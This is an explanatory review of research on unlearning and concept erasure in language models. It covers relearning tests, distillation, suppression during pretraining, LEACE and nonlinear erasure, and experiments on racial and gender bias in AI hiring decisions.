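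A developer has no oracle to copy, since making one would mean retraining without the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues therefore used gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to unlearn Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a new network. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. Distillation worked better when the unlearning had been more effective. In a similar experiment with arithmetic, RMU left more of the unwanted skill than maximum entropy did, and distillation helped it less.

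Distilling into an entirely new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They mixed its weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise

With α = 0 the network is unchanged, and with α and β both 1 it starts from scratch. The researchers then distilled the undamaged version into the damaged one. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% as much computing as that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

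In a more realistic experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the method still slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired this model too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data.

The results from the small logical networks are consistent with this. A distilled network did not recover the erased condition when trained on the other conditions, and its weights barely resembled the original ones. Distillation may not remove a stereotype, though, because the new network copies whatever the old one still expresses. If the hiring model answers fairly but still describes nurses as women and engineers as men, its successor will learn to do the same.

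### Suppressing knowledge while the model learns

A developer who can still influence pretraining can also combine filtering with active suppression, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for unwanted knowledge and removed the documents most related to medicine from the pretraining data, up to 20% of the text. Every 50 training steps, they took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting them.

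The researchers then measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
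| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining multiplied the amount by about 20, while RMU after pretraining multiplied it by only about 1.5. The same simple technique was far more effective during pretraining than in a finished model, where it leaves so much behind. General ability suffered little, but the models also got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Starting suppression later in pretraining increased resistance and, in the 521-million-weight model, reduced biology performance further.

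The protection is still limited. Every model relearned medicine, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining text. The researchers used slightly different settings for that model and pretrained each model only once. They do not know why the method works. It may leave less medical knowledge behind or arrange what remains in a way that makes medicine harder to learn.

Like filtering, the method depends on finding the documents that contain the unwanted pattern, so it works better for medicine than for a stereotype spread across many ordinary sentences.

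### What relearning speed proves

Much of this evidence depends on treating fast relearning as a sign of leftover knowledge, but a model can also learn quickly because it knows something related. A model that was never trained on the stereotype about group B would probably learn it from a few hundred documents, since it already understands jobs, groups and prejudice. Relearning speed is therefore informative only when compared with that of a model that has the same background knowledge but never learned the concept.

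The speech experiment included such a comparison. Plantinga and colleagues also trained a model on English before French. English is related to German, so this model had some useful experience without having heard any German. The model that had once known German needed 12.8% fewer steps than this one and 14.3% fewer than the French-only model, which implies that early English saved only about 2%. Most of the advantage therefore came from German itself rather than from a general familiarity with similar sounds.

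*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked several tests of forgetting on models whose internal state was known. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model the birthplaces of invented people, then made the models forget 48 of those birthplaces. For comparison, one set of models never learned those 48 facts. In another set, Kaleem froze the lower layers and applied unlearning only to the upper ones, so the facts had to remain in the lower layers even though the models no longer gave the answers.

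One measure of how well a test distinguishes these two sets is the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in the other, where 0.5 means the test cannot tell them apart. Questions about the birthplaces scored 0.51 to 0.58, so they barely distinguished the sets. Probes, relearning and a method that reads a provisional answer from the middle layers scored 0.65 to 1.00.

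To measure relearning, Kaleem trained each model on half of the forgotten birthplaces and tested it on the other half. Because one invented person's birthplace reveals nothing about another's, the model could not infer the other half from the new training data. Kaleem also compared the gain with the gain from training on people the model had not been trained on before.

The tests then gave conflicting results for real unlearning methods. In the Qwen3 model, probes scored close to 0.5 after NPO or RMU, which alone would suggest that the facts were gone. Relearning scored about 0.6 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU, which indicates that some information remained. This kind of probe detects only information that a weighted sum of activations can pick out, so the remaining information may have been stored in a form it could not detect.

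However, relearning speed does not measure how much knowledge is left. Kaleem placed the gains on a scale where 0 stood for the model that never learned the facts and 1 for the model that never forgot them. The RMU model scored 3.2, which is more than retained knowledge alone could explain. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models learned medicine more slowly than models that had seen little of it. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain this, so slow relearning can mean that training has created an obstacle. Luo and colleagues likewise found that relearning slowed down while their probes could still read the deleted expansions almost perfectly, apparently because the model first had to undo a stronger suppression.

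*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible forgotten knowledge remained inside unlearned models and compared this with how much the models later relearned. Among models unlearned with the same method, the correlation was 0.45 or 0.71, depending on how the researchers defined accessibility. The measure could predict which models would relearn more, but not which facts they would relearn.

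A simpler sign of suppression is that a model gives the right answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it would. In the Qwen3 experiments, the average log-probability of a person's true birth city was −11.4 for the never-taught model, but about −70 for the models with frozen lower layers. It was 23 to 46 lower than the never-taught model's after NPO and 8 lower after RMU. Some of this was general damage, since NPO also lowered the scores for people no model had learned about, but the scores for the forgotten facts fell further. Every unlearned model showed this sign, including those in which the probes had found no suppression.

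A developer could look for the same thing in the hiring model by comparing the probability it gives to "members of group B do worse in this job" with that of the same sentence about groups the training never mentioned. An unusually low probability for group B would suggest that the model has learned to avoid the sentence, but a model that had learned good evidence against the claim would also give it a low probability.

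Kaleem's relearning test would be harder to apply to stereotypes because the parts of a stereotype, unlike birthplaces, can be inferred from one another. After training on documents that say members of group B are slow to learn the job, a model could infer that they also need more supervision, even if it had never encountered the stereotype. To distinguish this inference from relearning, the developer would need a comparison model that had never learned the stereotype. Such a model may be impossible to train if the pattern is found throughout ordinary text.

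## Does erasing a concept from the internal representations remove the bias?

Fine-tuning and most unlearning methods leave much of a concept in the weights. Concept erasure edits the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. In the hiring example, it aims to stop the model from recognising who belongs to group B.

### Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

The idea predates today's language models. In the 2010s, many language programs represented each word by a word embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned from text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, and the differences between embeddings capture relations between words, so a program can use them to complete analogies. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy that embeddings trained on Google News completed with "homemaker".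 The researchers also had people rate word pairs that the embeddings generated. The pair "midwife" and "doctor" got ten votes for being biased and one for being appropriate.

Their remedy was to compute a gender direction from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she", then remove each neutral word's component along it:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

Here x is the word's embedding and u is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. If u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then x · u = 2 and x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. The method did not change words such as "mother" and "queen" because they are gendered by definition. Of the pairs generated after this treatment, "hostess" and "bartender" received the most votes for bias, with eight.

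Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the bias remained after erasure. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words in the original embeddings and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right half the time. The table covers the projection method and a method by Zhao and colleagues that trains new embeddings with gender concentrated in one coordinate, then drops that coordinate.

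| Method | Clusters match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Dropped coordinate | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

After the projection, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words, so words with the same stereotype stay together. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. They warned that a program for screening CVs could learn to favour some stereotypically male words and extend that preference to others, without using any explicitly gendered word. They tested words with extreme gender associations, so the figures may overstate the bias that remains in an average word.

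### How linear erasure works

One response, iterative nullspace projection, was to project more than once. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left, repeating this until the classifier does no better than chance. This often takes dozens of rounds, and every round also removes information unrelated to gender.

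*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for when to stop erasing. A linear probe is useless if and only if the average activation is the same for every class, for example for texts about women and texts about men. More precisely, no predictor of the form b + w · x can then achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two outputs is never more than the average of their two losses. The standard loss for training logistic probes is convex.

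With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss at the class average. If all the class averages coincide, the predictor gives the same output at that point for every class, so it cannot beat a constant guess. Conversely, if two averages differ, a predictor can beat the constant guess by making its output vary slightly along the difference between them.

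The eraser that follows from this condition is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part of the rescaled activations that varies with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two classes, this removes a single direction.

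In one comparison, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the 768-dimensional activations of BERT, a language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, after which a probe could still do better than guessing.

### Four points that pass the test

A small example shows what the guarantee does not cover. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. Class 0 consists of the points (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 1 of (1, 3) and (1, −3). The class averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which differ only in the first coordinate. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets the first one to its average, 0.

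The second coordinate is now ±1 for class 0 and ±3 for class 1, so both classes average 0. A logistic probe trained on these points can do no better than give every point a probability of 50%. But the rule "class 1 if the absolute value is above 2" classifies all four points correctly.

Even a linear rule can do better than chance here if we measure accuracy instead of a convex loss. The rule "class 1 if the value is above 2" classifies three of the four points correctly. Training a logistic probe would not produce this rule, because the loss on the misclassified point outweighs the gain on the other three.

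Language models are nonlinear, so a later layer could recover a concept that LEACE, a linear method, has erased from an earlier one. For example, a neural network can compute an absolute value with two simple units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased parts of speech at every layer in turn. This raised the prediction loss of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69, which suggests that linear erasure can remove information a model relies on. They did not know whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to store the concept nonlinearly instead.

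Real activations behave much like the four points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from the activations of four image models. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the images used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, the class averages no longer matched perfectly, so a linear probe scored 0.54 to 0.55. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the new images.

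### What it costs to defeat nonlinear probes

Nonlinear erasure is meant to make the whole distribution of activations, not only the average, the same for every class. Researchers often test it on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They run the biographies through a model, erase gender from its activations, and then train one classifier to recover gender and another to predict profession. If the erasure works well, the gender classifier does no better than guessing and the profession classifier is as accurate as it was before erasure.

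*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that makes the activations for women and men indistinguishable. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a network trained to remove nonlinear dependence on the concept. An optional term in the training uses task labels to protect the information the task needs.

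Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The first, the encoder, turns an activation x into a code z, and the second, the decoder, reconstructs x from z and the gender label c. Training minimises

loss = |x − decoder(z, c)|² + λD(z, c)

where D measures the statistical dependence between the code and gender, and λ sets how much this counts. The decoder gets gender from the label, so the code does not need to carry it, but the code does need everything else. The code then serves as the erased version of the activation.

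The table shows results for BERT's activations. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues, who ran it for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy at recovering gender | Accuracy at predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without task labels | about 56% | about 56% |
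| Obliviator, with task labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Hiding gender from a nonlinear probe therefore now lowers task accuracy by about 6 percentage points, down from around 25. On Llama-3.2-1B, the autoencoder kept about 81% accuracy on the task, although a probe could still recover gender 63% of the time. Simai and colleagues also proved that their method erases gender perfectly if the reconstruction is exact and the code is fully independent of gender, but they do not guarantee that training meets these conditions. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, because a model could in principle store a concept in something like an encrypted form.

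The same autoencoder can change a concept instead of erasing it, which is called steering, if the developer gives the decoder a different label. Simai and colleagues did this with toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B. Shifting each activation towards the "non-toxic" version lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074 and made it slightly less fluent.

### When the concept is correlated with the task

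Some of the loss is unavoidable, because in Bias in Bios gender and profession are correlated. Suppose a set of biographies contains only nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A perfect linear score gives every nurse 1 and every surgeon 0, so the women average 0.8 and the men 0.2. Linear erasure requires these averages to be equal. If nurses are still to score one point more than surgeons of the same gender, the men's scores have to rise by 0.6 relative to the women's:

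| | Surgeon | Nurse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Men | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A female nurse now scores only 0.4 points more than a male surgeon, so with a little noise a classifier will often confuse these two groups, which are the largest. Anyone who knows the profession can also now infer gender from the score, since male nurses score higher than female ones.

He and colleagues proved this in general. If a two-way task and a two-way concept are associated, linear erasure across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept readable among cases with the same task label. The same is true of perfect nonlinear erasure. Simai and colleagues avoid the conflict in their proof by assuming that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which they acknowledge is idealised.

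Erasing a concept can make a detector much worse at its task. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, the ranking score of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The score of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771.

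The researchers then equalised the averages separately within each diagnosis, which keeps any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis. The linear detector recovered to 0.865, and the attacker did no better than before (0.767). For a hiring model, the equivalent would be to hide differences between equally qualified members of the two groups while leaving the groups' average qualifications as they are. The developer would need to know who is qualified, which is hard if the recorded ratings are themselves biased.

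Erasure seems to reduce task accuracy less when the correlation is weak. Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested a collection of tweets with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and equal numbers in African-American and Standard American English. The dataset uses dialect as a label for race. Two older methods lowered accuracy at recovering that label from 88.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy at predicting mood fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%.

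### Removing stereotypes but keeping facts

A model that loses all information about gender also loses harmless facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. Bolukbasi and colleagues dealt with this by exempting a list of words. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) instead adds a constraint to the erasure method itself. The method, SPLICE, equalises the class averages for the unwanted concept, as LEACE does, but also requires the edited activations to vary with a second, wanted label exactly as before.

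In the test, a language model had to continue sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" with "he" or "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, which was high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which was high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table shows, for each score, how much a one-unit rise multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means the score has no effect.

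| Model and method | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

LEACE and SPLICE both removed the effect of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE. However, SPLICE made the factual effect stronger than in the original model in Llama 2, and removed almost a third of it in Llama 3.

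Holstege and colleagues got this result by editing only the last layer, just before the model chooses a word, and SPLICE sometimes failed in middle layers. The edit leaves everything the earlier layers compute about plumbers unchanged, so it is closer to changing what the model does than what it believes. They also proved that SPLICE loses its advantage over LEACE if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation, a common penalty on large weights. Both methods remove the same direction, and the new classifier can compensate for any difference in how they treat the rest of the activations. SPLICE is therefore mainly useful for a finished model whose last layer will stay fixed.

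### Does a clean probe result mean fair decisions?

Developers usually erase gender to make decisions fairer, so the decisions are the better test. One common measure is the gap in true positive rates. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses whom the classifier recognises as nurses minus the same share for male nurses. Researchers combine the gaps for all 28 professions into one figure.

When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE on BERT's activations, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. A linear gender probe would have stayed at chance throughout. The proof by He and colleagues suggests that the gap returned because LEACE equalises the averages for all women and all men but leaves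 differences between female and male nurses, which a refitted classifier can use.

Bias can also remain after erasure defeats a nonlinear probe. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes an eraser that left gender probes doing no better than guessing the more common gender. Classifiers trained on the erased activations predicted profession with 70.2% accuracy, and the gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.164 to 0.091. A second measure, which adds up the differences between how often the classifier predicts each profession for women and for men, fell from 0.572 to 0.391.

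If the activations contained no information about gender, any classifier that used them would predict the same mix of professions for women and men, and the second measure would be close to 0. The value of 0.391 implies that the activations still carried information about gender that the probes did not detect. Chance-level accuracy shows only that a particular probe, trained in a particular way, did not find the concept.

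Erasure can also leave a bias in place because the label covers too little of it. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on activations from BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to predict whether answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange were helpful. On the SuperUser site, the true positive rates for male and female authors, whose gender the researchers inferred from their names, differed by 11.6 percentage points. Erasing the gender label left that gap at 11.6 points, and on the site about English the gap went from 9.9 to 9.8 points.

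They then erased 50 directions that varied with what authors wrote about themselves in their profiles. This reduced the gaps a little more, to 10.4 and 9.5 points, and lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.9 points. Erasure worked far better for authors' reputation on the site, where erasing the label alone cut the Stack Overflow gap from 8.6 points to 0.2. Shao and colleagues think a label is often a coarse summary, while profiles contain many related cues. Gonen and Goldberg had found much the same in word embeddings, where the stereotype remained in the relations between words that were not explicitly gendered.

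Probes can also make the opposite error and detect something other than the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the concept's own features, and the probe still used other features. In Bias in Bios, a probe can predict that a nurse is a woman from the profession alone. A developer who erases until this probe fails will also erase information about the profession.

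A probe's accuracy also doesn't show which information the model uses. Parts of speech are easiest to read from BERT's early layers, but when Belrose and colleagues erased this information from one layer at a time, the model's performance dropped most at layer 11, near the end.

Simai and colleagues say that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", and Saillenfest warns that a model deprived of one attribute may rely more on proxies for it. A developer should therefore refit the classifier that will make the decisions, then compare its decisions for equally qualified people.

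Reducing the bias may not require hiding gender. Saillenfest also used the eraser in reverse, to turn the activations for a biography of a man into those for a similar biography of a woman, or vice versa. Training a classifier on 50,000 original biographies and 50,000 of these counterparts reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.171 to 0.105, almost as low as erasure had brought it. Accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%, although the mix of predicted professions still differed more between women and men than after erasure. The counterparts were imperfect. When Saillenfest converted some of them back into text, a man with a degree from a college in Erie, Pennsylvania, became a woman whose college was in South Carolina. Still, the classifier learned from the paired examples to give gender less weight, even though gender was as clear in the activations as before.

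## Is a model fairer when it ignores race and gender or when it notices them?

Concept erasure assumes that a model will treat people more fairly if it cannot tell which group they belong to. Two experiments from 2025 seem to give conflicting evidence on this. Karvonen and Marks stopped models from distinguishing job applicants by race or gender, and the gaps in interview rates almost disappeared. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues made a model more likely to read the words "black" and "white" as races, and it gave fewer stereotyped answers.

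### Instructions that work only in simple tests

Karvonen and Marks first tried the simplest remedy, telling the model to be fair. They tested four anti-bias instructions on 111 real IT résumés, changing only the names. One instruction was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another told the model neither to favour historically disadvantaged groups nor to discriminate against them. The main results average over all four instructions.

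With a simple prompt, the four open models the researchers tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black or female applicants.

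Meta's description praised a broad range of perspectives, which might have contributed to the gaps, but they were about as large after the researchers deleted every phrase related to diversity. They also appeared with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

Part of the increase may come from stricter standards. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. A fixed advantage in log-odds, the scale that Smolin and Wilder use, has less effect on acceptance rates when a model accepts almost everyone, so a lenient test can hide a bias. An advantage that produces an 11-point gap around an acceptance rate of 40% would produce one of about 5 points around 87%. The measured gap with the simple prompt was only 2 points, so stricter standards explain some of the increase but not all of it.

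Fairness instructions did even worse in small models. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) measured how much a model's decisions varied by race among equally qualified applicants, on a scale from 0 to 50. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its score in a hiring task from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other fairness instructions made it reject everyone.

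A model may be bad at working out what it would have decided without a piece of information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each decision with different combinations of race and gender, and one that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the log-odds of "yes" moved, on average, from the model's answer when neither was mentioned. A shift of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%.

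| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly narrowed the gaps between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. But the instructions also moved individual decisions further from those the models made without information about race or gender, which a comparison of group averages alone would not show.

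A better method was to let the model send a redacted version of the question to a fresh copy of itself. The models mostly followed the copy's answer when they received one. However, GPT-4.1 did this in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and a third of the redacted questions it sent still contained gendered pronouns.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy, affine concept editing, works on the activations. It starts from the usual difference between two groups' average activations, m₁ − m₂, which the researchers took from invented decision scenarios, not résumés. Three steps follow:

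1. Divide each coordinate of the difference by how much that coordinate usually varies, so that a few naturally large ones do not dominate. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
2. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = ½(m₁ · u + m₂ · u).
3. While the model reads an application, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose m₁ = (4, 9) and m₂ = (1, 1), and the two coordinates usually vary by 1 and 2. Dividing the difference, (3, 8), by these amounts gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). Along u, m₁ and m₂ lie at 9.6 and 1.4, so the midpoint is 5.5. The edit moves every applicant to 5.5 along u. An applicant with the activation (5, 5) lies at 7, so the edit moves this applicant back by 1.5, to (4.1, 3.8).

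Plain projection would have moved the applicant to 0, a distance of 7, even though neither group is near 0. That kind of edit damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

The researchers applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and every token. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on the anonymised CVs that hinted at race only through an alumni network. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the researchers had found the race direction in unrelated texts. The edit's success therefore suggests that race caused much of the gap.

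After the edit, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The edit also raised the share of applicants that Gemma-3 12B accepted with the realistic prompt from 53.5% to 67%. Raising one group's acceptance rate to the other's would add at most 6 points to the overall rate if the gap was 12, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient.

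In the running example, this edit stops the model from recognising group B but leaves its generalisation about the group in place. Karvonen and Marks likewise say that an edited model might still associate nursing with caregiving, and so perhaps with gender.

It is unclear how widely such edits generalise. Nguyen and Tan looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions in the model's activations that encodes an applicant's race. Copying one applicant's position along these directions to another should have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. In Gemma 2B, the effects matched in up to 85% of cases. Replacing each applicant's position in this subspace with the average over all races reduced the bias score in an admissions task from 13.5 to 5.8.

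Editing the subspace also worked for hiring decisions, cutting the score from 7.3 to 2.7. But when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, the edit lowered the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit did hardly better than averaging the entire activation. The researchers had even less success with Llama 3.2 3B.

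Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and deliberately took their directions from texts unlike the résumés. Their edit may have generalised better because their models were much larger or because they edited every layer instead of one, but neither experiment separates these explanations.

### A model that overlooks race

Sun and colleagues compared the base and aligned (post-trained) versions of Llama 3 70B. They wrote 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of stereotypes. Explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words. The table shows how often each version gave the answer biased against "black".

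| Test | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training had taught the model to reject the stereotype when someone stated it, but the model reproduced it more often when pairing words.

To find out why, the researchers examined the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a prompt about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, these activations favoured the answer "color" about as strongly as activations from prompts openly about colours. Activations for names such as DeShawn and Jake strongly favoured "race". The base model leaned only slightly towards race in every case. Sun and colleagues concluded that the aligned model had not represented race in the ambiguous prompts, so its training against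 racial stereotypes had no effect there.

They tested this by recording the model's activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", then inserting those activations into the implicit prompts. Stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The change worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as races reduced the figure further, to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers worked equally well and also cut explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. The original model failed to give a clear answer in 0.7% of cases, compared with 3.7% after fine-tuning only the early layers and 16.8% after fine-tuning all of them.

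Fine-tuning is weaker evidence for the explanation than the copied activations are, because many of the training answers described unequal treatment, such as Black and White employees experiencing workplace policies differently. Besides learning to notice race, the model may have learned that a question containing words such as "Black" and "White" is probably about discrimination.

### How both results can hold

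The two experiments differ in how likely the model is to miss race. A name or a college makes an applicant's race fairly clear, whereas "black" in a list of words may mean only the colour. When Sun and colleagues used names in the implicit test, the aligned Llama 3 70B gave the answer biased against Black people 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%. Like the hiring models, it leaned in favour of Black people.

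Post-training may have taught models a response to race that counteracts stereotypes and sometimes goes too far, which would fit both sets of results. The response would not start when a model overlooks race, so the word's negative associations would shape the answer. When the model does notice race, the response could give Black applicants an advantage.

Hiding race also affects the two measures differently. Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates for identical résumés, so a model that cannot tell the applicants apart will have no gap. In the word test, "black" and "white" still differ as colours when race is hidden, and the model still has to pair them with something.

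The choice of which layers to edit also matters. Sun and colleagues changed two words, mainly in early layers, so later layers could still use information about race. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, which left little of that information for later layers to use.

Much of the bias measured in the word test may have concerned colours rather than race. When the prompt said that the words were colours, the aligned model gave the biased answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same rate as without this information. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for an assistant, which has to consider how people will interpret its words. But if the model was pairing colours, the copied activations may have shifted it from colours to race instead of correcting a racial belief.

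A researcher could test this by copying activations from a phrase about black and white chess pieces. If stereotyped answers fell just as much, awareness of race would not be the cause of the drop.

It is unclear whether noticing race helps a model disregard it or makes the model favour one group. To settle this, a researcher could strengthen an aligned model's representation of race while it screens Karvonen and Marks's applications. The gap between groups should shrink if noticing race helps the model disregard it, and grow if noticing triggers a preference. The researcher would also need to weaken the representation, repeat both changes in early and late layers, and run the base model for comparison. Giving the same models the word test with names would show whether one mechanism explains both tasks. None of these studies combined these tests.

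### What newer models do

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 base and aligned models the same hiring task, covering 177 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants with different qualifications. The résumés explicitly stated each applicant's race, gender and disability status. The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, but disabled applicants 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

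The researchers compared ten aligned models with their base versions and found that post-training had made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large. But the base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, and post-training also made qualifications count 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. Much of the increase therefore comes from aligned models choosing more decisively.

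The researchers also measured how a demographic label affected the choice at each layer of Olmo-3-32B. Post-training barely changed this effect in the early layers, but in the later layers it made the labels for women and Black applicants count more in their favour. This is consistent with the model recognising the group first and then applying a learned response, but the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the decisions would change too.

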